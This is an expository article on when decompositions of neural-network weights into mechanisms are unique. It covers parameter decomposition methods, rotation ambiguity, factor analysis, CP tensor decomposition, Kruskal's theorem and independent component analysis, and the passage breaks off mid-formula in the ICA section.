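# When a Decomposition of Network Parameters into Mechanisms Is Unique

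## What it means to split a network's weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computation. These methods write the network's weights, the numbers set by training, as a sum of parts. Each part is a candidate for one mechanism, a piece of the computation that the network uses on some inputs and doesn't need on others. The weights can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the methods impose requirements on the parts. Sometimes only one decomposition meets those requirements. When many do, a method still returns one of them, and its output doesn't show that the choice was arbitrary.

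### Weights, activations and rank

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies a vector x by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors passed between layers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay the same. Joining the entries of all the weight matrices into one long list gives the parameter vector θ, a point in a space with one dimension per weight. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes 24 matrices of a small language model, which together hold about 28 million weights.

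The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A rank-one matrix is the outer product UVᵀ of two vectors. Applying it to an input x multiplies the write vector U by the dot product of x with the read vector V. A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. A parameter component is more general: it is one term in the sum for θ, and it may have a higher rank and span several matrices. Ablating a part means multiplying it by a number less than 1 and as low as 0, then checking whether the output changes.

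Neurons, the single entries of an activation vector, are a natural but poor choice of parts, because one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input that it tracks) than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between them.

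A standard toy model has five inputs, few of them nonzero at a time. A matrix W maps them to two dimensions, and its transpose, followed by a ReLU, maps them back to five. After training, the five columns of W can point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Because W has rank two, two subcomponents can build it, but most inputs would then need both. Giving each column its own subcomponent takes five subcomponents but uses fewer at once. When only the third input is nonzero, the other four subcomponents multiply it by zero, so ablating them changes nothing. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) recovered this five-way split in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. A parameter decomposition therefore aims to minimize the number of subcomponents the network needs on each input, which the literature calls L0, rather than the total number.

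### What a decomposition must satisfy

In January 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* with Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) followed in June 2025 and replaced full parameter vectors with rank-one subcomponents, which take much less memory to store. Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD, April 2026) tests the parts with the most damaging ablations it can find, and was the first of the three to decompose a whole language model.

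The methods differ in their loss functions but share most of their requirements. The parts must add up to the weights, θ = P₁ + … + P_C. This is stricter than requiring the parts to reproduce the network's behaviour, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Each input must also require only a few parts. In the VPD decomposition, each position in a text requires 205 subcomponents on average, about 2% of the 9,972 in use overall.

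Each part must also be simple, since otherwise the whole network could count as a single part. Low rank is the usual measure of simplicity, but it is imperfect. If two rank-one mechanisms read from different directions a and b but write to the same direction U, their sum is U(a + b)ᵀ, which is also rank-one, so requiring low rank does not separate them.

A further requirement concerns the parts that an input does not need. It must be possible to ablate them in any combination and by any amount without changing the output. Bushnaq and colleagues call this mechanistic faithfulness. In symbols, each part c has a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1 on input x, and

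f(x; m₁P₁ + … + m_C P_C) ≈ f(x; θ) for every choice of multipliers m_c between g_c(x) and 1.

We can remove a part with causal importance 0, keep it whole, or scale it down to, say, 40%, but we have to keep a part with causal importance 1 whole.

The other requirements would be nearly useless without the requirement that ablating unneeded parts, in any combination and by any amount, leaves the output unchanged. Braun and colleagues give a counterexample built from expert networks, each good at one of the target network's tasks and otherwise unrelated to it. The parts are the experts' weights, plus a filler part equal to θ minus the sum of the experts. These parts add up exactly to θ, and a single expert suffices on every input, yet the experts reveal nothing about how the target network works. Any other set of such experts would do as well, so there is no limit to the number of these false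 decompositions. Requiring ablation in any combination rules them out, because half ablating the filler while leaving in an unneeded expert produces a meaningless mixture of weights, which should break the output.

The requirements also conflict. Merging two parts that usually act together reduces the number of parts in use but makes the merged part more complex, so someone has to choose how to weigh one against the other. The APD formulation sets this trade-off with a single number. At one extreme all the parts merge into the original network, and at the other every part has rank one. A claim that a decomposition is unique therefore always means that it is unique for a given trade-off and a given tolerance in the "≈" above.

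All of this assumes weight linearity, meaning that the weights of the separate mechanisms add up to the weights of the network. Braun and colleagues regard whether this holds in realistic networks as an empirical question. If it doesn't, there may be no decomposition that meets the requirements, in which case the question of uniqueness does not arise.

### Four grades of non-uniqueness

In statistics, a model is identifiable when the data, under stated assumptions, determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable when it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. For parameter decomposition, the standards are the requirements above. Given the weights and a distribution of inputs, a decomposition is identifiable if no other set of parts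 meets these requirements equally well.

No decomposition is strictly unique, because some changes are always possible. Some matter much more than others, so it helps to rank them from mildest to worst.

Reordering the subcomponents does not change the decomposition, and neither does replacing U with 5U and V with V/5, since the product UVᵀ stays the same. A decomposition is essentially unique if it is fixed except for such reorderings and rescalings, and no theorem in this area establishes more than that.

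A finite set of tied answers still leaves ambiguity, but if the set is small, one can check whether a claim holds for every answer in it. For example, the logical function "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of A and B is true) can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", with no continuous range of options between them. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on this function, enumerated its subnetworks, and found many that compute it perfectly on their own. They did not require parts that sum to the weights or survive ablation in any combination, so their result illustrates a tie but does not show that parameter decompositions have ties.

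The subcomponents within a block can vary continuously. Suppose that the toy model above has a 2×2 identity matrix I between its two halves, which passes the two-dimensional activation along unchanged. I has rank two, so it takes at least two subcomponents to build. These can use the horizontal and vertical directions or any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors r₁ and r₂, because r₁r₁ᵀ + r₂r₂ᵀ = I for every such pair. All pairs work equally well as long as every input needs the whole of I. If an input's activation lay exactly along r₁, it would need only one subcomponent from that pair, which would then start to satisfy the minimality requirement better than other pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues found the same freedom on a larger scale in another toy model, where SPD split one output matrix into 50 subcomponents that individually look like noise. They always act together, and only their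 sum is meaningful. The decomposition is then unique up to blocks, meaning that the group's sum is fixed but can be divided into subcomponents in different ways.

With full rotation freedom, nothing restricts how the parts of a weight matrix can be mixed. If the columns of two matrices U and V hold all the write and read vectors of a weight matrix W, then W = UVᵀ = (UM)(VM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ for any invertible matrix M. Unless some requirement rules out all but a few choices of M, the individual parts are only a choice of coordinates. Barez and colleagues describe a case inside transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The layers of a transformer pass information through a shared vector, the residual stream, and no operation there singles out particular axes, so rotating the basis preserves the computation. In the hidden layers of the MLP blocks, by contrast, a nonlinear function acts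 on each neuron separately, which singles out the neuron axes. Much of the theory of uniqueness is a search for structure that singles out the parts of a decomposition in a similar way.

### Three questions about uniqueness

The word "identifiable" turns up in three different debates, and results from one do not carry over to the others.

One question is whether a network's weights can be recovered from its outputs on every possible input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, trace this question to work by Sussmann (1992) and Fefferman (1994) on networks with smooth nonlinearities. For ReLU networks, they prove that whenever the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, there is an open region of weight settings that the network's function determines, up to reordering the neurons and rescaling each one. They also prove that other open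 regions contain networks whose weights can vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the function, even though removing any neuron would change it.

Whether a network's function determines its weights is mostly irrelevant to parameter decomposition, because the weights are already known. Even if the function determines them uniquely, they can still be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. The two issues are easy to confuse. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025), for example, presents unique recovery of the weights, "up to trivial ambiguities", as the basis for interpreting the hidden representations. That is reasonable if the hidden neurons are the units one wants to interpret, but it doesn't settle how to split the weights when mechanisms spread across many neurons, which is the case parameter decomposition was built for.

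Another debate is whether a decomposition determines how people describe it. Two people who agree on the parts may still describe them differently, and no theorem about weights can settle that disagreement. For example, if a high activation stands for "true", a neuron may compute "and", but if a high activation stands for "false" in both its inputs and its output, the same neuron computes "or". Méloux and colleagues found several valid interpretations of the same circuit in terms of logic gates.

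The question here is whether the weights and the data together fix the decomposition. The data matter because the requirements refer to inputs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) shows that a dataset can be too narrow to determine the decomposition. On a small set of inputs, the activations span only a few of the available directions. Adding a component perpendicular to all of those activations to a subcomponent's read vector V leaves its behavior on those inputs unchanged. A filler part that reads only from the unused directions can then make the parts sum to the original weights again, and it also has no effect on those inputs. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-block language model using only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", the parts reproduced the model's output on both, but ablating them did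 heavy damage on ordinary text. Whether the decomposition of the same weights is well determined or arbitrary can therefore depend on the dataset.

Uniqueness affects how to interpret claims like "this component does X". In a smaller model, Vigouroux and Sharkey found a subcomponent that is active on indentation in CSS, the styling language of web pages, but not on indentation in Python. This shows that the network contains a unit for CSS indentation only if the requirements for a decomposition fix this particular subcomponent. If it belongs to a block, an equally good decomposition may spread the same role over several parts, and the network has no separate unit for CSS indentation, only a larger unit that includes it. This is one reason why researchers compare runs from different random seeds. It is also why Barez and colleagues advise treating the output of sparse autoencoders, a related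 method that decomposes activations rather than weights, as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic position that an explanation only has to support correct predictions or useful interventions, so several explanations can coexist. That is surely enough for some purposes, but the choice of coordinates can change an intervention's effect. For example, ablating one of the two parts of the identity matrix erases the information along r₁, and what that information is depends on the angle at which the method stopped.

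## Why one matrix has many factorizations and a three-way tensor often has one

The freedom to choose an angle inside a block comes from ordinary matrix algebra. A matrix of rank two or more can be split into rank-one pieces in many ways, but several matrices built from the same pieces, with different weights on each, often determine those pieces uniquely. Psychologists worked out much of this between the 1940s and the 1970s because they wanted to know whether the "factors" they extracted from tables of test scores were real or just one of many possible choices of coordinates.

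### The freedom in a single matrix

The factorization W = UVᵀ is not unique, because W also equals (UM)(M⁻¹Vᵀ) for any invertible matrix M. In this second factorization, the columns of UM are the write vectors and the rows of M⁻¹Vᵀ are the read vectors.

The matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (3, 2) can be built from the write vectors (1, 1) and (1, 2) and the read vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first subcomponent has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), and the second has rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). If M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). Inserting M and its inverse between the write and read factors changes the write vectors to (1, 1) and (2, 3) and the read vectors to (0, −1) and (1, 1). The first subcomponent now has rows (0, −1) and (0, −1), and the second has rows (2, 2) and (3, 3). This pair also adds up to W, and W alone gives no basis for preferring either pair.

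The amount of freedom grows quickly with the rank. For a matrix of rank k, M has k² entries. Of these degrees of freedom, k only rescale the separate parts, which is harmless, and the other k(k − 1) can be chosen freely. That leaves 2 free numbers at rank two and 9,900 at rank 100. This freedom is usually called rotation ambiguity, although M can also stretch and shear.

The best-known way to pick one factorization is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes W as σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … . The write vectors u have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the read vectors v. The singular values σ are positive numbers in descending order. Every matrix has an SVD, and if its singular values all differ, the SVD is unique except that each u can change sign together with its v.

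This uniqueness comes entirely from requiring the directions to be perpendicular. In the example, the singular values are about 4.24 and 0.24, and the write directions are (0.53, 0.85) and (0.85, −0.53). If a network had learned two mechanisms that write to (1, 1) and (1, 2), the SVD could not return them, because those directions are only about 18 degrees apart. The SVD also can't return more parts than the rank of the matrix, so it can't produce the five-way split of the pentagon model. When two singular values are equal, requiring perpendicular directions no longer makes the decomposition unique. For example, both singular values of the 2×2 identity matrix are 1, so any perpendicular pair of directions builds it equally well.

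Before parameter decomposition appeared in 2025, interpretability researchers applied the SVD to transformer weights and looked for meaning in the individual singular vectors. The SVD is quick to compute and needs no data, but without data it can't show which parts of a matrix a given input uses.

### The rotation problem in factor analysis

Factor analysis explains a table of test scores by a small number of hidden factors. The score of person i on test j is a sum over these factors, x_ji = a_j1F_1i + a_j2F_2i + …, plus a remainder specific to that score. The loading a_j1 measures how strongly the first factor affects test j, and F_1i measures how much of that factor person i has. Apart from the remainder, the table is a product of two matrices, so M and its inverse can be inserted between them here too. Psychologists call the choice of M the rotation problem.

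*Foundations of the PARAFAC procedure* (Harshman, 1970) illustrates the ambiguity of matrix factorization with the dispute over human intelligence. From the same correlations between tests, one analyst can derive a single general ability plus many uncorrelated specific skills, and another can derive a set of correlated basic abilities. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone called the search for one right answer "an illusory hunt for absolutes". Harshman accepted this where factors serve only as a convenient description. But two accounts that fit the same correlations equally well can lead to different predictions about other things, such as which abilities a drug or a brain injury would disrupt together.

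The usual remedy was to choose the rotation with "simple structure", in which each test depends strongly on as few factors as possible. This resembles the requirement that each input need few subcomponents. Harshman objected that simple structure finds the true factors only if they are simple. If they aren't, the criterion distorts them in the same way in every study. Agreement between studies is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer. The objection applies only partly to parameter decomposition, where having few active parts is part of the definition of a mechanism rather than a guess about a hidden cause. Still, agreement between repeated runs shows at most that the criterion selects one answer.

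*“Parallel Proportional Profiles” and other Principles for Determining the Choice of Factors* (Cattell, 1944) offers a different remedy. It compares seven principles for choosing a rotation and argues that parallel proportional profiles is the most fundamental. This principle uses scores from two occasions on which the same factors operate with different strengths. If a factor is real, all its loadings should rise or fall by the same proportion from one occasion to the other. Suppose verbal ability doubles in influence and numerical ability triples. Then all the verbal loadings double and all the numerical loadings triple, but the loadings of a mixture of the two don't change by any common multiple, so it can be recognized as a mixture.

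Cattell had a working procedure only for uncorrelated factors, and an early trial went badly. In a study of hunger and thirst, one group of rats varied more in food deprivation and another in water deprivation, which should have suited the method well. In a later account that Harshman quotes, Cattell doubted that proportional profiles had given a meaningful solution, but said that simple structure had given easily recognizable drives.

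Harshman built the principle into the model itself, instead of the rotation step, by multiplying each factor's contribution by a weight for the occasion. This allowed the factors to be correlated. A test on speech used the pitch and first three resonant frequencies of 11 people's voices as they said 8 vowels. The three factors it found matched three dimensions of vowel quality that phoneticians had proposed on other grounds: how open the vowel is, how far forward the tongue is, and whether the lips are rounded. Harshman could not tell which of two factors stood for tongue position and which for lip rounding, because across the eight vowels one of those dimensions rises steadily as the other falls. The model had determined the factors, but naming these two would have required recordings of other vowels.

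### The CP decomposition

Scores indexed by person, test and occasion form a three-way tensor, an array T with entries T_ijk. A rank-one tensor has entries a_i b_j c_k, the products of the entries of three vectors. The CP decomposition writes T as the shortest possible sum of such terms:

T_ijk = a_i1 b_j1 c_k1 + a_i2 b_j2 c_k2 + … + a_iR b_jR c_kR.

The number of terms, R, is the rank of the tensor. The three kinds of vectors form the columns of the factor matrices A, B and C, respectively. F. L. Hitchcock introduced the decomposition, and others rediscovered it several times (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2013, *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors*). Its names include canonical polyadic decomposition, CANDECOMP and PARAFAC.

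Fixing the third index of the tensor at k gives a matrix, the slice X_k = A D_k Bᵀ, where D_k is the diagonal matrix with row k of C on its diagonal. All the slices therefore share the same write vectors (in A) and the same read vectors (in B), and only the weights on the pairs change, as in Cattell's principle.

*Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation* (2025) defines a CP decomposition as essentially unique when its factors can only be reordered and rescaled. The factors need not be orthogonal. Harshman and Lundy (1996), in *Uniqueness Proof for a Family of Models Sharing Features of Tucker's Three-Mode*, call this uniqueness the intrinsic axis property, because fitting the model also fixes the direction of its axes, without a separate rotation step.

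### Why two slices can be enough

The simplest proof of uniqueness is also a procedure for finding the factors, usually known as Jennrich's method or simultaneous diagonalization. For example, suppose the first slice, X₁, is the matrix W from above, with weight 1 on both of its original subcomponents. The second slice, X₂, has weight 2 on the first subcomponent and weight 3 on the second, so its rows are (5, 3) and (8, 6).

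No weighted sum of the other pair of subcomponents, the one that M produced, equals X₂. The first part of that pair has zeros in its first column, so the first column of X₂ would have to be a multiple of (2, 3), the first column of the second part, but it is (5, 8), which is not a multiple of (2, 3).

The method finds the right pair from the two slices alone, in four steps.

1. Invert the first slice. X₁⁻¹ has rows (2, −1) and (−3, 2).
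2. Multiply the second slice by this inverse. X₂X₁⁻¹ has rows (1, 1) and (−2, 4).
3. Find the eigenvectors of the product, the directions that it only stretches. They are (1, 1), which it stretches by 2, and (1, 2), which it stretches by 3. These are the original write vectors, and the stretching factors (the eigenvalues) are the weight ratios.
4. Put the write vectors into A and compute A⁻¹X₁. Its rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the original read vectors.

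It works because the read vectors cancel. With A and B square and invertible,

X₂X₁⁻¹ = (A D₂ Bᵀ)(A D₁ Bᵀ)⁻¹ = A (D₂D₁⁻¹) A⁻¹.

The right-hand side is a diagonal matrix of weight ratios, written in the basis of A's columns. A single slice can be written in any basis, given suitable read vectors, but only the columns of A make the relation between the two slices diagonal.

Harshman (1972), in *Determination and Proof of Minimum Uniqueness Conditions for PARAFAC1*, proved that nothing else can fit. Write any rival set of write vectors as AT for some invertible matrix T, and let S be the inverse of T. If the rival set also reproduces both slices, every entry of S satisfies

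s_ab = q_a · s_ab · p_b,

where p_b is the weight ratio of original factor b and q_a is a number belonging to rival factor a. Wherever s_ab is not zero, p_b must equal 1/q_a. Two nonzero entries in the same row of S would therefore require two original factors with the same ratio. If all the ratios differ, each row of S has exactly one nonzero entry, and the rival factors are the original ones in another order and at another scale.

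In this proof, two slices can determine any number of factors, provided that A and B each have linearly independent columns and every factor has a nonzero weight in both slices. If A and B have more rows than columns, a pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse. Although the method is named after Robert Jennrich, the theorem he proved for Harshman's 1970 monograph also required C to have linearly independent columns, and therefore at least as many slices as factors.

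Factors that are tied when two slices are compared can sometimes be separated by using more slices. Suppose three factors have weights 1, 1 and 1 in the first slice, 1, 1 and 2 in the second, and 1, 2 and 1 in the third. Comparing the first slice with the second leaves factors one and two tied, and comparing it with the third leaves factors one and three tied. But the second slice plus three times the third has weights 4, 7 and 5, which all differ, so comparing this combination with the first slice separates all three factors. In general, when A and B have independent columns, the decomposition is essentially unique as long as no two columns of C are proportional.

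### Kruskal's theorem

Jennrich's method fails when there are more factors than dimensions, because then the columns of A or B can't be linearly independent. This is normal under superposition. Joseph Kruskal's theorem, from *Three-way arrays* (1977), covers many such cases.

The theorem depends on a strict version of rank. The Kruskal rank k_A of a matrix A is the largest k for which every set of k columns is linearly independent, whereas ordinary rank requires only one independent set of k columns. For example, the columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 3 but Kruskal rank 2, because the fourth is the sum of the first two. A matrix with two proportional columns has a Kruskal rank of at most 1.

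Kruskal proved that a decomposition into R terms is essentially unique, and that no shorter one exists, if

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2.

| Example | R | k_A, k_B, k_C | Sum | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two slices above | 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 6 |
| The same factors, both doubled in the second slice | 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Four write and four read vectors in three dimensions, no three of either kind in a plane, with four independent weight columns | 4 | 3, 3, 4 | 10 | 10 |
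| Five write vectors forming a pentagon, with five independent read vectors and weight columns | 5 | 2, 5, 5 | 12 | 12 |
| The third example with three write vectors in one plane | 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 10 |

The pentagon's five directions lie in a plane, so any two are independent but any three are not, and k_A is only 2. The decomposition is still unique if the other two matrices have five independent columns each, which compensates for the low k_A. A method that requires orthogonal directions could not find all five, because a plane holds at most two. A weight matrix by itself has no third index, so Kruskal's theorem does not apply to it until some further source of variation supplies one.

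The decomposition in the last example is unique even though it fails Kruskal's test, so Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not, in general, necessary. As late as 2002, ten Berge and Sidiropoulos noted in *On Uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC* that nobody had found a counterexample to its necessity. According to Domanov and De Lathauwer, the condition is necessary for two or three terms, and for four terms if each factor matrix has a Kruskal rank equal to its ordinary rank. The last example does not meet that requirement on ranks.

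*A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) gives a finer test that covers this example. It checks every group of two or more terms, rather than the worst set of columns in each matrix separately. For a group of n terms, the numbers of dimensions spanned by the write vectors, the read vectors and the weight columns must add up to at least 2n + 2. In the example, the three write vectors in one plane span only two dimensions, but the matching read vectors and weight columns span three each, so the sum is 8, the minimum for a group of three. The whole set of four gives 3 + 3 + 4 = 10, which is also the minimum.

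Domanov and De Lathauwer list two necessary conditions for a decomposition with at least two terms to be essentially unique. First, all three Kruskal ranks must be at least 2, so no factor matrix may contain two proportional columns. Second, for any two of the factor matrices, the R rank-one matrices formed by pairing their corresponding columns must be linearly independent.

Uniqueness is easier to obtain with more indices. For a tensor with N indices, the Kruskal ranks must sum to at least 2R + N − 1, according to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026). A fourth index therefore adds another Kruskal rank to the sum but raises the required total by only 1.

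Uniqueness can be guaranteed for many more terms with a generic bound, which holds for almost all tensors and leaves out exceptions of total probability zero. For a 10 × 10 × 10 tensor, Kruskal's theorem covers at most 14 terms, since the three Kruskal ranks can't sum to more than 30. The generic bound in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* covers up to 34. However, that bound concerns factors drawn at random. Training does not draw weights at random, and a trained network with repeated or aligned directions could easily be one of the exceptions.

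### How uniqueness fails

Suppose that two columns of C are proportional, with c₂ = 2c₁. The first two terms of the decomposition then combine into

(a₁b₁ᵀ + 2a₂b₂ᵀ) ∘ c₁,

where ∘ means that each slice is the matrix in brackets multiplied by the matching entry of c₁. Every slice contains the same matrix, only at a different scale. It has rank two, and inside it the whole freedom of M returns. The same thing happens if two columns of A or of B are proportional, because the remaining pairs of vectors then form an ordinary matrix.

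Harshman's 1972 proof shows that when two factors have the same weight ratio, only those two lose their uniqueness. If three factors have weight ratios of 2, 2 and 3, the third is still fixed. The product X₂X₁⁻¹ has the eigenvalue 2 for every direction in a certain plane. That plane and the sum of the first two terms are fixed, but any two independent directions in the plane can serve as the write vectors for those terms. Harshman had seen uniqueness break down in stages in computer experiments two years earlier, and the proof explained why.

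*Decompositions of a Higher-Order Tensor in Block Terms* (De Lathauwer, 2008) formalizes this partial freedom by allowing each term to be a block of higher rank. In one version, each term has the form (A_r B_rᵀ) ∘ c_r, where A_r and B_r have several columns each. Under suitable conditions the decomposition into blocks is essentially unique, yet each A_r B_rᵀ can still be factorized in many ways. The general framework also allows blocks that extend in all three directions. It includes the CP decomposition, in which every block has rank one, and the Tucker decomposition, in which the whole tensor is a single block.

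The Tucker decomposition gives up uniqueness altogether. It writes

T_ijk = Σ g_pqs · u_ip · v_jq · w_ks,

with a sum over all combinations of p, q and s. In a CP decomposition, the second write vector meets only the second read vector and the second weight column. In a Tucker decomposition any write vector may meet any read vector, and the core tensor, with entries g_pqs, records how strongly each combination counts. If M mixes the write vectors, M⁻¹ can mix the core to compensate, and the fit doesn't change. There is a three-way version of the SVD, from De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle (2000) in *A Multilinear Singular Value Decomposition*, that settles the choice by imposing perpendicularity, and a strong analogy connects its uniqueness properties with those of the matrix SVD. It therefore shares the weakness of the SVD: the axes are right only if the true ones happen to be perpendicular.

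Uniqueness depends on the third index changing only the strengths of otherwise fixed parts, so a third index alone is not enough. The parts can interact and still be unique, as Harshman and Lundy showed with a model between CP and Tucker. Its slices are X_k = A D_k H E_k Bᵀ, where the diagonal matrices D_k and E_k change from slice to slice and the interaction matrix H stays the same. They proved that the axes are unique if A, B and H have full rank, A and B have the same number of columns, no entry of H is zero, and the weights vary enough. Enough variation means at least 9 suitable slices for two factors and at least 36 for three, whereas CP can be unique with only two slices. Harshman and Lundy believed that some of these conditions were stricter than necessary.

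### When a unique answer is unstable

All these theorems depend on whether weights are exactly proportional. In practice, weights come close to being proportional, and the decomposition is then unique in theory but very sensitive to error.

In the two-slice example, the same small errors turn the write vectors much further when the weight ratios are close. With ratios of 2 and 3, the bottom row of X₂ was (8, 6). If small errors change it to (8.02, 6.01), Jennrich's method returns the write vectors (1, 0.99) and (1, 2.01), each turned by less than 0.3 degrees. With ratios of 2 and 2.01, X₂ has rows (4.01, 2.01) and (6.02, 4.02), and with exact arithmetic the method still returns the correct vectors, (1, 1) and (1, 2). Adding the same errors changes the bottom row to (6.04, 4.03), and the method then returns (1, 0.38) and (1, 2.62), with the first vector turned by 24 degrees.

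If the errors have the opposite sign, the bottom row becomes (6.00, 4.01) and the eigenvalues of X₂X₁⁻¹ are complex. No real write vectors then fit the two slices with two terms, so an error of about a third of one percent is enough to eliminate the decomposition.

The pair as a whole is much more robust to noise than either member. Both noisy versions have nearly the same slices as the exact one and differ only in how they divide them into two parts. Near-proportional factors therefore behave much like a block, even though the theorem applies to them individually. Whether two factors are too close to proportional to separate reliably depends on the size of the error relative to the gap between the ratios. Here the errors were 0.01 and 0.02, and the gap was 0.01.

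De Jonghe, Pham and Ishteva (2026) state in *Robust Basis Spline Decoupling for the Compression of Transformer Models* that uniqueness of the CP decomposition does not hold in noisy or approximate settings. This is correct for exact uniqueness, since many sets of factors can fit within a given tolerance. The theorems can still be useful for noisy data, because Kruskal's theorem has a robust form, which the 2021 generalization cites. As the example with ratios of 2 and 3 illustrates, such a result can show that when the factors are clearly distinct, all the sets that fit well lie close together.

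The SVD always gives a best approximation of a matrix at a given rank, but a tensor may have no best approximation with a given number of terms when that number is two or more. Tarasov and colleagues point out that this happens for a set of tensors with positive volume, so it is not a rare exception. An optimizer can then keep improving the fit without ever reaching a best one. Even where a unique decomposition exists, computing it is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known for the worst cases, although efficient methods based on eigenvalues exist under extra conditions.

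Near-proportional factors also slow the fitting. In Harshman's vowel data, the speaker weights of two of the three factors correlated at 0.90, and the fitting program had great difficulty converging. Earlier tests on artificial data had shown the same effect at lower correlations. Harshman checked for uniqueness by starting the program from many different positions and seeing whether it always reached the same solution. When two factors are nearly proportional, runs that stop early can give different solutions even though the exact decomposition is unique.

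## When mixed sources can be separated

Often the data form a single table, with no third index. Independent component analysis (ICA) can still find the parts of such a table by assuming they come from hidden sources that vary independently. Sparse coding instead assumes that only a few sources are active at a time, which is closer to what parameter decomposition requires. Either assumption can make the answer unique, but the conditions differ considerably in how much data they need and how varied it must be.

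### What remains after removing correlations

The ICA model is x = As. The vector s holds n hidden sources, x holds n measurements, and the mixing matrix A records how strongly each source enters each measurement. In the usual example, two microphones record two people talking at once. We observe only x and want to find both A and s. We can give every source mean 0 and variance 1, because we can offset any change in a source's scale by rescaling its column of A.

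Independent sources are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix of x is AAᵀ. If the mixing matrix has the SVD A = USVᵀ, then AAᵀ = US²Uᵀ, so the covariance determines U and S but not V. Whitening computes z = S⁻¹Uᵀx, whose entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Substituting x = As gives z = Vᵀs, so the whitened data are the sources after an unknown rotation, possibly with a reflection. For n sources, specifying that rotation takes n(n − 1)/2 numbers, which is one for two sources and 4,950 for 100. A plain matrix factorization of rank 100 leaves about twice as many numbers undetermined.

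In an example from *An introduction to independent component analysis*, De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle (2000) mixed a sine wave with a block wave that jumps between 1 and −1. Whitening produced two uncorrelated signals that resembled neither source, because the rotation V, by 60 degrees, remained. Rotating those signals by any angle leaves them uncorrelated, so the 60-degree angle cannot be found from their correlations.

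### Why Gaussian sources stay mixed

If the sources are Gaussian (their values follow the bell curve), no other statistic determines V either. The joint density of n independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 depends only on the length of s, which a rotation doesn't change. The whitened data therefore have the same distribution for every V, so more data cannot help. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, point out that this is the rotation problem of classical factor analysis, which assumes Gaussian factors.

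*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) proves that the rotation ambiguity disappears for other sources. Suppose A is invertible, the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. If a linear transformation of x has independent entries, those entries are the original sources, apart from their order, scale and sign.

Comon's proof relies on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, a result from the 1950s about two weighted sums of the same independent variables. If the sums are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both must be Gaussian.

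Let y = Bs be another set of independent sources with variance 1, which makes B orthogonal. If a source appears in two components of y, the theorem implies that it is Gaussian. Each non-Gaussian source therefore appears in exactly one component, and its column in B has a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1. With at most one Gaussian source, at least n − 1 columns have this form. Any remaining column must be perpendicular to all of them, so its only nonzero entry, also 1 or −1, is in the remaining row. B can therefore only reorder the sources and flip their signs.

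By the same argument, when several sources are Gaussian, ICA still recovers each non-Gaussian source but recovers the Gaussian ones only as a block, because they can be rotated among themselves. A coarser task is to find only the space that contains all the non-Gaussian signals. Theis, Kawanabe and Müller (2011) proved in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction* that this space is unique exactly when it has the smallest possible dimension.

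*Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited* (Theis, 2004) gives a more direct proof, using the second derivatives of the log density. For independent sources, the log density is a sum with one term per source, so its matrix of second derivatives, H, is diagonal. For the rival sources this matrix becomes BHBᵀ, which must also be diagonal. In the version by Hyvärinen and colleagues, the sources have finite variance and their log densities have continuous second derivatives. The second derivative for a non-Gaussian source changes from point to point, so there is a point where the diagonal entries of H all differ. The eigenvectors of BHBᵀ are then unique up to sign, so B can again only reorder the sources and flip their signs. For Gaussian sources, H equals −I everywhere, and B(−I)Bᵀ = −I for every rotation B. Jennrich's method needs distinct weight ratios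 for the same reason, because repeated eigenvalues don't determine unique eigenvectors.

### How ICA becomes a tensor decomposition

The link to tensors is exact. Covariances use products of two measurements, and the next useful statistic usually takes products of four. For variables with mean 0, the fourth-order cumulant is

Cum(a, b, c, d) = E[abcd] − E[ab]E[cd] − E[ac]E[bd] − E[ad]E[bc],

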